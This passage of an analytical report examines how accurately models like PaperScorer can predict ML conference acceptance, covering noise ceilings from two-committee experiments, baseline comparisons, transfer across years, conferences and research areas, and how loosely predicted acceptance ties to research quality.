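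The simulation may still be too optimistic. If each committee averages three such ratings, the two averages should have a correlation of about 0.75, but Cortes and Lawrence observed 0.55. They compare this with an expected 0.50, which is the correlation their model implies between two single reviewers, not two averages. Reviewers on the same committee seem to have agreed with each other more than their individual opinions would explain, perhaps because they discussed the papers.

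Authors are not much more consistent. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, authors with one accepted and one rejected paper ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors disagreed on how to rank their joint papers about as often. PaperScorer's AUC of 0.736 means it ranks the accepted paper higher in 74% of random pairs, slightly more often than the authors did. But the authors ranked their papers by scientific contribution, not chance of acceptance, and two papers by one author are probably closer in quality than a random pair.

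### From disagreement to a noise ceiling

Suppose each paper has a latent acceptance probability p, the chance that a freshly drawn committee would accept it, and that committees decide independently. Two committees disagree about the paper with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all papers gives

E[p] = a and E[2p(1 − p)] = d

where a is the acceptance rate and d the disagreement rate. Konan and colleagues set a to 0.26 and d to 0.23, from which it follows that E[p²] = a − d/2 = 0.145.

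The best possible predictor would have the exact p of every paper but no information about the luck of the draw. It would predict acceptance whenever p is above one half and be right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The noise ceiling is the average of that quantity over all papers. On a balanced test set, accepted papers are more common than at the conference, so the best rule is to predict acceptance whenever p is above a. Its accuracy is

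½ + E|p − a| / (4a(1 − a))

Both ceilings depend on how p is distributed across papers, but the experiment gives only two averages. Konan and colleagues therefore assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In the fitted distribution, Beta(0.39, 1.10), most papers have a low chance of acceptance and a minority are spread over the rest of the range. The resulting ceilings are 83.3% at the natural acceptance rate and 80.2% on a balanced set. They treat the 80.2% as a soft reference point rather than a hard limit.

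Other distributions fit the experiment equally well. Suppose that 51% of papers are certain rejects, 3% are certain accepts and 46% are coin flips. Half of the coin flips are accepted, for an acceptance rate of 3% + 23% = 26%. Two committees disagree on half of the coin flips, or 23% of all papers. At the natural acceptance rate, a perfect predictor is right on all the certain papers and half of the coin flips, or 77% of papers. On a balanced set, it should accept every coin flip. It then correctly classifies all the accepted papers and 51/74, or 69%, of the rejected ones, for an accuracy of about 84.5%.

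At the other extreme, there might be only two kinds of paper, with 83% having a 13% chance of acceptance and 17% having an 87% chance. These figures also reproduce the experiment's results.

| Distribution of latent acceptance probabilities | Ceiling at natural rate | Ceiling on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.39, 1.10) | 83.3% | 80.2% |
| Certain rejects, coin flips, certain accepts | 77% | 84.5% |
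| Weak papers (13%) and strong papers (87%) | 87% | 77% |

At the natural rate, with 26% acceptance and 23% disagreement, the accuracy ceiling must lie between 77% and 87%. Real papers' chances of acceptance probably vary more smoothly than in either extreme case, so the Beta figures are a reasonable guess, but the experiment cannot confirm them.

Sending each paper to three committees would help tell the models apart, because the share of papers that all three accept depends on the distribution. That share would be 9.9% under the Beta model, 8.8% with coin flips and 11.5% with two kinds of paper. These differences are small, so distinguishing the Beta model from the coin flips would take a few thousand papers.

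The inputs are uncertain too. Konan and colleagues' 26% is close to the overall NeurIPS 2021 acceptance rate of 25.6%, but the experiment had raised that rate by a point because papers in it needed only one favourable committee to be accepted. The committees in the experiment accepted only 22.7% of their papers on average. The 882 papers also include 118 that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews, which Beygelzimer and colleagues count as agreement between committees. Without these papers, the acceptance rate is 26.2%, but the disagreement rate rises to 26.6%.

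### A second committee as the predictor

A noise ceiling is the accuracy of an ideal predictor that nobody can build. Treating one NeurIPS committee's decisions as predictions of the other's on the same papers gives a more concrete benchmark.

With the rounded figures, both committees accept 14.5% of papers. The predicting committee therefore catches 14.5/26, or 56%, of the accepted papers. It wrongly accepts 11.5% of all papers, so its reject recall is 62.5/74, or 84%. The average of the two recalls is its accuracy on a balanced set, about 70%. The raw counts give somewhat lower results:

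| Data | Accept recall | Reject recall | Balanced accuracy | Ceiling under a Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures (26% and 23%) | 56% | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| NeurIPS 2021, all 882 papers | 49% | 85% | 67% | 79% |
| NeurIPS 2021, without withdrawn papers | 49% | 82% | 66% | 76% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 51% | 82% | 67% | 77% |

PaperScorer's 68.3% falls within this range of 66% to 70%. PaperScorer appears to match a conference's decisions about as well as a second committee would, although that committee would have several experts, a rebuttal and a discussion.

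The second committee rejects more papers than PaperScorer does, but this difference in cutoffs doesn't seem to change the result. If PaperScorer's scores for accepted and rejected papers roughly follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC implies that a stricter cutoff that identified 82% of the rejected papers would still identify about 49% of the accepted ones. The second committee has the same recalls when withdrawn papers are left out.

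The comparison is between different conferences and years. ICLR has a public discussion and a different reviewer pool, and its decisions in 2025 and 2026 could be more or less consistent than those of NeurIPS in 2021. The difference in acceptance rates probably matters less. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline rejects as accepts, the acceptance rate rose to 34.4%, but their figures imply that a second committee's balanced accuracy would still have been about 67%.

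PaperScorer also had advantages over a second committee, because it was given the revised papers and had been trained on other decisions from the same years.

A model can match a second committee's accuracy without matching its judgment, because their errors have different causes. The committee loses accuracy mainly through randomness in its own decisions. If a conference could convene many committees for each paper and take a majority vote, the vote would approach the ceiling at the natural rate. PaperScorer gives the same answer every time, so running it repeatedly would not raise its 68% accuracy. If the ceiling is near 80%, the 12-point gap comes from evidence that PaperScorer doesn't use or that is missing from the files it reads.

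### Random errors and shared preferences

Random decisions lower a model's measured accuracy, but they do not bias what it learns. If a paper's latent acceptance probability is p and the model predicts q, the expected training loss is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

which is smallest when q = p. Suppose the training set contains many similar papers that each have a 70% chance of acceptance. About 70% of them carry the label Accept, and the model lowers its loss most by predicting 0.7. Luck in the individual decisions means that the model needs more papers to settle on that figure, but it does not push the prediction up or down. This may be why removing borderline papers from the training data did not reliably help Konan and colleagues. The labels of those papers are noisy but not misleading on average.

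Noise in the test labels makes models harder to compare. If chance reverses a share ε of the labels in each class of a balanced test set, a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of

A − ε(2A − 1)

so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. When ε is 20%, a real difference of 5 points appears as 3. Detecting it reliably then takes almost three times as many test papers. The ICLR test set has about 1,670, and several of the differences that Konan and colleagues report between models are only 1 to 3 points.

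A preference that most reviewers share does not average out in this way, because every committee drawn from the same pool will tend to share it. Suppose ICLR's reviewers favour one topic, so that papers of equal quality have a 35% chance of acceptance if they are about that topic and a 25% chance otherwise. The preference is then part of the latent acceptance probability, and an ideal learner's estimates converge to 35% and 25% as it gets more data.

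Two-committee experiments cannot detect a preference that both committees share. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that choose papers by their number of references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence also see an advantage in some inconsistency, since errors that vary between committees are less likely to exclude the same kind of paper every time.

A noise ceiling is therefore a limit on predicting decisions, not on judging research.

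In small groups of papers, chance can also look like a preference. If an unusually strict area chair handles most of one year's papers on a narrow topic, the topic's acceptance rate falls. A model trained on that year's decisions may then learn to score papers on the topic lower, and only data from other years or other area chairs would correct it.

### Why papers with middling ratings are hardest

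If noise limits accuracy, models should do worst on papers near the acceptance threshold. Konan and colleagues sorted papers by their percentile rank in reviewer ratings and measured accuracy at each level. All the models were most accurate on the lowest-rated papers and close to chance on those in the middle. PaperScorer's image model was also accurate on the highest-rated papers, whereas GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much less so. The image model's advantage over them therefore comes largely from recognising papers that reviewers liked.

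PaperScorer's accuracy dips most between the 40th and 50th percentiles. What this means depends on which papers Konan and colleagues ranked. If they ranked only the papers in their balanced dataset, the acceptance threshold lies near the 50th percentile, and decisions in the dip are close to random. If they ranked all submissions, ICLR rejected most papers at that level, so chance accuracy would mean that the models failed on fairly predictable decisions. Their filter for borderline papers was centred on the 50th percentile, which fits the balanced ranking better.

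Wen's models also fell to about 50% accuracy on borderline papers, even though they used reviewers' ratings. Something other than the ratings, such as the discussion, the area chair's view or chance, decides these cases.

Forecasts are least reliable for borderline papers, whose authors would benefit most from them. High overall accuracy does not help these authors, because it comes mainly from papers whose outcome an experienced researcher might also have guessed. Test reports should therefore show accuracy by rating level as well as the average.

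### Accuracy at the real acceptance rate

Konan and colleagues tested PaperScorer on ICLR papers with the real proportions of accepted and rejected papers, which shows how it would do at a real conference. Its image model was 65.6% accurate, but rejecting every paper would have been 68.7% accurate, because ICLR had accepted only 31.3% of them.

The image model was right 47% of the time when it predicted acceptance and 82% of the time when it predicted rejection. At these rates, it would label about 470 of 1,000 papers Accept, although ICLR accepted only 313 per 1,000. About 220 of those predictions would be correct.

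The model is less accurate than always rejecting mostly because its cutoff suits a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Under the same assumption of bell-shaped scores, a model with an AUC of 0.736 could reach about 73% accuracy with a stricter cutoff. That would be 4 percentage points better than always rejecting, but the model would miss about two thirds of the accepted papers.

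At an acceptance rate of 26%, rejecting every paper is right 74% of the time. Because decisions are partly random, the highest accuracy a perfect predictor could reach is between 77% and 87%. If the coin-flip model is right, it is 77%, only 3 points better than rejecting everything. Accuracy at the real acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned. It is more informative to compare the papers a model predicts will be accepted with those it predicts will be rejected. The first group has a 47% chance of acceptance and the second 18%, compared with 31% overall.

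The result also depends on how the dataset treats withdrawn papers. Excluding them, ICLR accepted about 40% of papers in 2025 and 2026, so a rate of 31% suggests that the natural mix counts many withdrawn papers as rejections after all, or that it reflects some other sampling choice. If 40% of the papers were accepted, PaperScorer's recalls on the balanced test imply an accuracy of about 68%, clearly better than the 60% from rejecting every paper.

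On arXiv papers, where PaperScorer is more accurate, its Accept predictions were right 56% of the time and its Reject predictions 91%. Its recalls on a balanced test set imply an overall accuracy of about 79% at these papers' natural acceptance rate, compared with 75% for rejecting every paper. The arXiv labels are less certain because Konan and colleagues inferred which papers had been rejected.

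### Why a lower error than a human reviewer's proves little

Noise also complicates comparisons between a model's ratings and those of individual reviewers. Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer predicts ratings with a mean squared error of 1.43, against 2.34 for a human expert. They describe this as a 48.77% reduction, although the two numbers give 39%. With either figure, CycleReviewer appears much more reliable than a human reviewer.

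Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Weng and colleagues randomly set aside one reviewer per paper and used the average rating of the others as a stand-in. They then measured how far the set-aside reviewer's rating and CycleReviewer's rating were from that average.

Suppose ratings vary between papers with variance t, and reviewers of the same paper vary around its underlying value with variance s. If a paper has n reviewers with independent errors, the target is an average of n − 1 ratings and has its own error variance of s/(n − 1). The reviewer who was set aside has an expected squared error of

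s + s/(n − 1)

A program that gives every paper the overall average rating has an expected squared error of

t + s/(n − 1)

The program beats the human reviewer whenever t is smaller than s, even though it doesn't read the papers. The Cortes and Lawrence estimates for NeurIPS 2014 meet this condition, with t = 1.28 and s = 1.27 + 0.24 = 1.51. The 0.24 is included because uncorrected ratings also reflect differences in leniency between reviewers.

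For Weng and colleagues' ICLR 2024 papers, the reviewers' error of 2.34 implies an s of about 1.6 to 1.8, depending on whether a paper has three or four reviewers. They do not report t. The papers used to test OpenReviewer had ratings with a spread of 1.2. If that describes the papers' average ratings, and the ICLR 2024 papers varied by a similar amount, t would be about 0.9 to 1.0. The expected errors are then:

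| Prediction | NeurIPS 2014, four reviewers | ICLR 2024, estimated unless reported |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's rating | 2.01 | 2.34 (reported) |
| The same rating for every paper | 1.78 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| CycleReviewer | – | 1.43 (reported) |
| One reviewer's rating, moved towards the average | 1.20 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

On these estimates, a program that gives every paper the same score would achieve about three quarters of CycleReviewer's advantage over a human reviewer. It would also have beaten all six prompted models in the test, whose errors ranged from 3.02 to 6.61.

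The last row of the table shows how much of the human's error is a matter of scale. Squared error penalises bold ratings heavily. A reviewer who gives a 3 or an 8 may be right about the direction but will often be far from the average of the others. Multiplying each reviewer's distance from the overall average by t/(t + s), which is between 0.3 and 0.5 here, reduces the error to

ts/(t + s) + s/(n − 1)

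This adjustment uses no new information about the paper, yet it would probably bring a single human reviewer level with CycleReviewer or slightly ahead. CycleReviewer learned from thousands of ratings how far to stay from the extremes, and it also averages several simulated reviewers, which moves its ratings even closer to the middle. Human reviewers have no reason to hedge, because a conference asks for their own opinion, not a forecast of their colleagues' average.

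A fairer test would apply the same adjustment to the human ratings, or compare how well the model and the reviewer rank the papers. It should also include the error from guessing the same rating for every paper, which takes only a few lines of code to calculate from the ratings.

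## Testing on later years, other conferences and other research areas

The accuracies so far were measured on papers that closely resemble the training papers. PaperScorer's test set, for instance, is a random tenth of the papers from the ICLR rounds that also supplied its training data. A model can do well on such a test by recognising good research or by learning what ICLR's reviewers liked in those years. To separate the two, researchers can test the model on a different year, conference or research area from the one it was trained on.

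| Test | If accuracy holds | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| A later year | The model has learned standards that outlast one round | Tastes have changed, or the later decisions are harder to predict |
| Another conference | It has learned standards that conferences share | It has learned one conference's preferences, or the two datasets differ in some other way |
| Only papers from the same area | It can tell stronger from weaker papers on one subject | It was partly predicting from the subject |

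A model could pass all three tests without recognising quality. If every conference and area favours longer papers, a model that measures length will pass too. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the data usually allow more than one explanation.

### Accuracy on ICLR 2026

Konan and colleagues trained models on ICLR papers up to 2025, then trained others on the same papers plus those from 2026:

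| Training papers | Images, tested on 2025 | Images, tested on 2026 | Text, tested on 2025 | Text, tested on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2025 | 68.1% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 63.5% |
| Up to 2026 | 70.9% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% |
| Change | +2.8 | +3.9 | +1.1 | +0.2 |

They conclude that training on earlier years transfers poorly to 2026 and that any predictor in use will need regular retraining. Adding 2026 papers to the training set raised the image model's accuracy on 2026 papers from 62.6% to 66.5%, but it also raised accuracy on 2025 papers by 2.8 points, presumably because the training set grew from about 12,800 papers to 21,141. Only 1.1 points of the improvement are therefore specific to 2026. The text model improved less on 2026 papers than on 2025 papers. With roughly 680 test papers from 2025 and 990 from 2026, differences this small could easily be chance.

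Even after training on 2026 papers, the image model was 4.4 points less accurate on 2026 than on 2025, and the text model 5.7 points. Outdated training data cannot explain that part of the decline. The 2026 decisions may have been harder to predict from the papers.

In that case other models should have done worse too. Konan and colleagues report that accuracy and AUC dropped sharply from 2025 to 2026 for PaperScorer, DeepReviewer and the general-purpose models. However, their breakdown for GPT-5.5, reading page images, gives 61% on 339 ICLR papers from 2025 and 65% on 495 from 2026. These results show no sign of a sharp decline, though the samples are too small to rule out a slight one.

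### How the ICLR 2026 process differed

The leak of authors' and reviewers' names is the most obvious possible explanation. According to ICLR's own timeline, discussion between authors and reviewers ran for a little over two of the planned three weeks before the organisers froze it, although Konan and colleagues write that ICLR allowed none that year.

The organisers restored the original reviews because they had received reports that people might have been exploiting the fault in OpenReview since 11 November. Any score change after that date could have resulted from pressure on the reviewer. The newly assigned area chairs could still read what authors and reviewers had written. ICLR put them in groups of three to consult on difficult cases and gave them until 6 January to finish.

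This could have made decisions less predictable. If a reviewer had misunderstood a paper and corrected the score during the discussion, the score went back to the original, and the new area chair had to notice the correction in the comments. By the formula for noisy test labels, about one in ten decisions would have to be reversed at random, on top of the usual noise, for chance alone to lower the image model's accuracy from 70.9% to 66.5%.

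ICLR found that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which is evidence against that much extra randomness in the area chairs' decisions. This finding doesn't show that the reviewers' opinions were as well founded as usual. If more reviews than usual contained uncorrected mistakes, decisions could follow the reviews as closely as before and still be harder to predict from the paper.

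Konan and colleagues also point to the gap in average ratings between accepted and rejected papers, which was 1.44 points in 2026, the smallest in their data. This is weak evidence that the papers or the standards were different. The 2026 ratings, unlike the others, were from before the discussion, and the rating form had changed to allow a 0. The gap was also almost as small in 2021, at 1.50, when the discussion went ahead normally.

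Rules based on absolute ratings need updating. Accepted papers had an average rating of 5.40 in 2026, so Wen's cutoff of 5.8 would probably reject most of them.

ICLR also started rejecting papers with invented references before they reached the decision stage. It ran detectors for machine-written text on all submissions and told area chairs which ones had a high proportion of it. A model trained on earlier years has no examples of decisions made with such warnings.

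ICLR 2027 papers would be a better test. A model trained only up to 2025 should do better on them than on 2026 papers if the incident caused the decline, and worse if standards are drifting. The 2027 discussion lasts only two weeks, so the process still won't match earlier years exactly. Researchers could also repeat the test on earlier rounds, for example by training on 2020 to 2022 and testing on 2023 and 2025. If accuracy fell steadily as the gap between training and test years grew, that would point to changing standards rather than to one unusual year.

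### Transfer between ICLR and other conferences

Konan and colleagues also tested their ICLR models on the arXiv dataset, and their arXiv models on ICLR. For the image models the results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accept recall | Reject recall | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | ICLR | 69.2% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 0.736 |
| ICLR | arXiv, ICLR papers only | 78.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% | – |
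| ICLR | arXiv, all venues | 50.1% | 78.2% | 64.2% | 0.719 |
| arXiv | arXiv, all venues | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 0.843 |
| arXiv | ICLR | 52.5% | 68.9% | 60.7% | 0.653 |

Each model missed about half of the accepted papers in the other dataset. Konan and colleagues tried to correct this by using a small labelled sample from that dataset to choose a new cutoff. Accept recall then rose above 88%, but reject recall fell below 40% and accuracy stayed the same. Even the best cutoff for the test papers barely helped. The researchers conclude that the problem is how the models rank papers, not the cutoff.

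The AUCs suggest that most of what the models learned from ICLR carries over to other conferences. The ICLR image model ranks arXiv papers almost as well as ICLR papers (0.719 against 0.736), and the ICLR text model ranks them equally well (0.723 against 0.721). The text model's cutoff is badly placed for arXiv papers, so it accepts only 28% of the accepted ones and is 59.5% accurate. A better cutoff would give about 66% if its scores roughly follow bell curves. However, both models still lack whatever allows the arXiv-trained image model to reach an AUC of 0.843.

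That extra knowledge doesn't seem to help the model judge ICLR papers. The larger arXiv training set raised the image model's accuracy by 6.0 points on arXiv papers but by only 0.9 points on ICLR papers, and the model's AUC on ICLR papers fell from 0.676 to 0.653. Much of what the model learned from the additional papers was therefore specific to the arXiv set. It may have learned other conferences' preferences, or some feature of how Konan and colleagues assembled the data.

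Yang and Wang also ran the small arXiv-trained text model on their ICLR test papers. Its AUC was 0.670, lower than that of the ICLR-trained version or their simple regression, even though 160 of the test papers' titles also appear in the arXiv training data. Its ranking of the papers had a correlation of 0.626 with the ICLR-trained model's ranking, lower than the 0.731 between the ICLR-trained model and the regression. The ranking therefore depended more on which papers a model was trained on than on whether it was a word-counting program or a language model with three billion parameters.

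### Whether noisy arXiv labels explain the poor transfer

The arXiv rejections are inferred, so some of these labels are wrong, which would lower the ICLR model's measured accuracy. But the arXiv-trained model is 77.5% accurate on the same labels, so random errors cannot explain why the ICLR model reaches only 64.2%.

The ICLR model also fails mainly on accepted papers, whose labels are reliable because Konan and colleagues matched the papers to published conference lists. Errors in the inferred rejections would not affect accept recall.

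The ICLR model found 78.3% of the accepted ICLR papers in the arXiv set, compared with 50.1% of accepted papers across all venues, even though all the papers went through the same conversion. The 78.3% is consistent with 36 out of 46 papers, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points, so the result is still well above 50%. If some of these papers were also in the ICLR training set, the figure is too high. Otherwise, this is fairly good evidence that the model does poorly on other conferences' papers rather than on arXiv files in general.

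Systematic errors are a more serious possibility than random ones. A model trained on arXiv can gain accuracy by recognising papers that were revised after review or preprints too recent to appear in a conference list, and neither helps on ICLR. This would explain both the high AUC of 0.843 and the poor transfer to ICLR, even if the conferences' standards were the same. The current data are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from such patterns.

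A cleaner test needs confirmed rejections from another large conference. The public NeurIPS records are unsuitable because they include only the rejected papers that authors chose to publish. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to use the 2024 records in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* and judged those papers too unrepresentative. But the NeurIPS or ICML organisers could run the released ICLR model on their complete records without publishing any papers.

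### Accuracy by conference

The arXiv-trained image model matched or beat both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the seven conferences with the most papers in the arXiv set. Gemini tied with it on one computer-vision conference, CVPR, and beat it on another, ICCV. Konan and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models are especially good at judging papers full of images.

AAAI, a general artificial-intelligence conference, is an exception. PaperScorer's accuracy on it was close to 90%, which is higher than the noise ceiling should allow if AAAI's decisions are about as consistent as those of NeurIPS. The ceiling depends on the average distance between papers' latent acceptance probabilities and the acceptance rate. That distance cannot be larger than the standard deviation of the probabilities, which is 0.278 with the NeurIPS 2021 figures, so even a perfect predictor could not exceed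 about 86%, however the probabilities are distributed. Either AAAI's committees agree with each other much more than NeurIPS committees do, or PaperScorer is predicting something other than their decisions.

The latter is more likely, given the near-chance results of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Both are about 68% accurate on the arXiv set as a whole, so they have some ability to tell accepted papers from implied rejects. If AAAI's accepted papers were so clearly better that a 7-billion-parameter model could identify nine in ten, the larger models should detect some of the difference.

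Many of the implied rejects may never have been submitted to AAAI, because their authors used its template for a preprint or a smaller event. The accepted and rejected papers may also come from different years. Someone could check both by looking up a hundred of the implied rejects and comparing the dates of the two groups. Running the ICLR-trained model on the AAAI papers would help too. If it performs near chance while the arXiv-trained model reaches 90%, the difference probably comes from the files.

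### Acceptance rates by research area

Konan and colleagues' regression on countable features includes how often a paper uses terms from various fields. These are the standardised weights for five of them:

| Terms | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and proofs | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Computer vision | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Federated learning and privacy | −0.07 | −0.06 |
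| Graph learning | −0.08 | −0.01 |

Federated learning trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place, and graph learning deals with networks such as molecules or social connections. The weights are small compared with the 0.47 for paper length, but a paper about graphs may use graph terms far more often than the average paper. At four standard deviations above average, a weight of −0.08 would lower a 50% chance of acceptance to about 42%. The term lists are also crude. For example, "edge" counts both as a graph term and as a term for efficient computing on small devices.

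Xu and colleagues measured acceptance rates directly, using 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They grouped the papers into topics by content and compared the 146 topics with enough papers. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, and topic rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. With so many topics, the highest and lowest rates partly reflect chance, but 19 topics still differed from the average after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. These included medical imaging, which had a below-average rate, and robot manipulation, which had an above-average one.

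Some of these differences don't last. The acceptance rate for graph and geometry learning fell from 4.9 percentage points above ICLR's average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026. The rate for papers on test-time scaling, which gives a model more computation while it answers, fell from 55.9% in 2025 to 37.5% in 2026, as the number of papers grew from 34 to 323. Xu and colleagues list ten emerging topics and ten established ones that were shrinking or growing slowly. The emerging topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025, against 27.5% for the established ones. In 2026 the averages were 32.5% and 24.6%. A model that learned from 2025 decisions that test-time scaling papers are usually accepted would have overestimated their chances in 2026.

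Models that weren't trained on ICLR decisions also favour some research areas over others. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) used a GPT model to rank ICLR 2024 papers by comparing them in pairs. ICLR had accepted half of the papers on learning theory, but the GPT ranking would have accepted only 12%. The ranking would have accepted more papers than ICLR did in applied areas such as robotics. A general-purpose model is therefore not a neutral standard for judging whether ICLR favours an area.

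### How much accuracy a model can get from the area alone

Suppose a conference has two equally large areas. It accepts 40% of the papers in one and 20% in the other, for an overall rate of 30%. A model that recognises the area and nothing else labels every paper in the 40% area Accept and every other paper Reject. Of each 200 papers, 100 per area, the conference accepts 40 and 20:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
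|---|---|---|
| 40% area, model answers Accept | 40 | 60 |
| 20% area, model answers Reject | 20 | 80 |

The model correctly classifies 40 of 60 accepted papers (66.7%) and 80 of 140 rejected papers (57.1%). On a balanced test set it is 61.9% accurate without judging any of the papers, slightly better than the 61.1% of Konan and colleagues' regression on about sixty features. At the real acceptance rate the model would be only 60% accurate, while rejecting every paper would be 70% accurate.

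For two equal areas with acceptance rates a₁ and a₂ and average a, the balanced accuracy is

½ + (a₁ − a₂) / (8a(1 − a))

The gap in this example is larger than most of the differences at ICLR. In 2025, emerging topics averaged 40.5% and established topics 27.5%, and with those rates the formula gives about 57%. So area differences could account for some of PaperScorer's 18-point advantage over guessing, but probably not most of it.

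### Why acceptance rates differ between areas

An area may have a high acceptance rate because its authors submit better papers, because its reviewers are less strict, or because the conference wants more papers on the topic. A model that learns the difference in acceptance rates between areas learns something about quality only if the papers are better. Even then, it judges each paper by the quality of other papers in the same area.

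A high reviewer score can reflect a lenient reviewer as well as a good paper, so Xu and colleagues asked whether papers with the same score had the same chance of acceptance in every topic. At an average score of about 5.0, the five most successful topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6%, compared with 6.6% for the five least successful.

That comparison exaggerates the typical difference. With about 80 papers per topic, comparing the top five and bottom five of 55 topics would show a gap of nearly 20 points by chance alone. Xu and colleagues also pooled six years, and a 5.0 was a much better score in 2026 than in 2025, so topics that grew in 2026 may look favoured. In 2026 alone, two topics typically differed by 6 points at this score, and the middle 80% of topics spanned about 15 points. Chance would produce a spread of roughly that size if each topic had about 75 papers at that score.

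Their regression is better evidence because it fits the relation between score and acceptance separately for each year. Topic still improved the predictions, but only slightly (p = 0.028). So most of the difference between areas comes from the papers or their scores, before the area chair makes a decision.

Xu and colleagues tested simple versions of several explanations. If fast-growing areas attracted weaker papers, their acceptance rates should have fallen more, but growth was almost unrelated to change in acceptance rate (correlation −0.05). If demanding areas had more expert reviewers, those reviewers should have reported more confidence, but they did not. Neither result rules out differences in quality or strictness, because growth can attract strong authors as well as weak ones, and confidence is a poor measure of expertise.

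Three further tests would help to separate the causes.

A researcher can compute AUC using only pairs of papers from the same area and year. Knowing the area doesn't help rank these pairs, so the difference from the ordinary AUC shows how much the model gained from knowing it. Testing PaperScorer this way would need no new training, because its weights are public and ICLR has recorded each paper's primary area since 2024. If area information is independent of everything else the model uses, and scores roughly follow bell curves, removing the effect of area acceptance rates of 40.5% and 27.5% would lower its accuracy only from 68% to about 67%. With rates of 40% and 20%, accuracy would fall to about 64%. The test would not explain why the areas differ.

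Comparing the same area across years and conferences helps explain why areas fare differently. Demand for a topic should rise and fall with fashion, whereas a community's strictness probably changes slowly. Graph learning's fall of almost 11 points in two years therefore looks more like a change in demand or in who submits than like reviewers gradually becoming stricter. To separate strictness from quality, a conference could look at reviewers who handle papers in both of the areas being compared. If they also give one area lower scores, its papers are probably weaker, or at least those reviewers share the wider preference. Outsiders cannot run this test because OpenReview does not publish reviewers' names.

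*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained models to pick the more cited of two papers, then tested them on 245 pairs matched by topic and 541 matched by author and institution. Accuracy on these pairs was 8.3 to 11.8 points higher than that of the untrained models, so the training had taught them more than which subjects or institutions attract citations. NAIPv2 applies the same idea during training by matching papers by field and year.

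To test directly whether a model scores papers higher for their topic, a researcher could take a method that works on both images and graphs, write two versions of the paper with equally strong results, and compare the model's scores. The comparison cannot show why the topic matters, because a model will learn to give a topic higher scores whenever papers on it succeed more often, even if they succeed because they are better. The two versions will also differ in baselines, datasets and figures, which could affect the scores. A topic change that moved PaperScorer's score by 10 points out of 100 would be well beyond the effect of ordinary rewording, which was under 2 points in Yang and Wang's experiment.

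### Institutional prestige

A conference may also favour well-known universities and companies. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, and PaperScorer's training files omit them, but a reviewer can often find a preprint by searching for the title. Jung and colleagues found a higher acceptance rate for papers posted on arXiv. Prestige could explain this, but authors may also be more willing to post papers they are confident about. Comparing preprints posted before the reviews with those posted after the decisions would help separate the two explanations, since the later ones cannot have revealed anyone's identity to a reviewer.

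Names alone seem to predict decisions poorly, since the BERT model trained only on author information did barely better than always predicting rejection. But a small model may not have learned which institutions are prestigious, and the result doesn't show what a reviewer would do with the same information.

The ICLR 2026 leak exposed the names for about 45% of submissions, but it seems to be of limited use as a natural experiment. ICLR restored the original reviews, so the names could only have influenced the new area chairs, and only if they looked at the leaked file.

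Anonymous papers can still contain signs that they come from a prestigious institution. For example, a large company can afford bigger experiments, and a model may learn to associate those with acceptance. OpenReview also reveals who wrote rejected papers, so a researcher could rank PaperScorer's test papers within each institution, in the same way as within each area. If PaperScorer's AUC among papers from a single university is close to 0.736, the model is not relying much on differences between institutions.

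## Testing whether predicted acceptance tracks research quality

A model that predicted decisions well in every year, conference and research area would still only be predicting decisions. People who use such a model to judge research want more than a forecast. Their reason for trusting it usually runs like this:

1. Conference decisions track research quality.
2. The model's score tracks conference decisions.
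3. So the model's score tracks research quality.

Predicted acceptance correlates to some degree with actual acceptance, and actual acceptance with research quality, but this doesn't guarantee that predicted acceptance correlates with quality. Suppose a committee gives each paper two unrelated marks of equal weight, one for quality and one for fit with the venue's tastes, and accepts the papers with the highest totals. Each mark correlates with the total at 0.71. A model that has learned only the venue's tastes would predict acceptance to some degree, but its score would have no correlation with quality.

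### How loosely two correlations fix a third

Let a be the correlation between a model's score and reviewer ratings, and b the correlation between ratings and some measure of quality. The correlation c between the score and that measure must satisfy

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The formula comes from drawing each measure as an arrow, so that the correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the score is 61° from the ratings and the ratings are 76° from quality, the angle between score and quality can be anywhere from 15° (the difference) to 137° (the sum).

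PaperScorer's score correlates with reviewer ratings at a = 0.48 on its ICLR test papers. On the 2025 papers, ratings correlate at about b = 0.25 with later citations, the most common stand-in for quality. Given these two values, the correlation between the score and citations could be anywhere from about −0.73 to 0.97 (ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), or 0.12 ± 0.85). These limits are only illustrative because the two correlations come from different samples, with the 0.48 including papers from 2026.

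Neither extreme is likely. For c to be −0.73, the model would have to learn almost exactly the part of reviewers' taste that correlates negatively with citations. If score and citations were unrelated among papers with the same rating, c would equal ab, or 0.12. But the formula guarantees a positive c only when a² + b² exceeds 1. With a at 0.48, ratings would have to correlate with quality above about 0.88, and even the average ratings of two NeurIPS committees correlated with each other at only 0.55. Finding c therefore requires measuring it directly.

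### PaperScorer's scores and later citations

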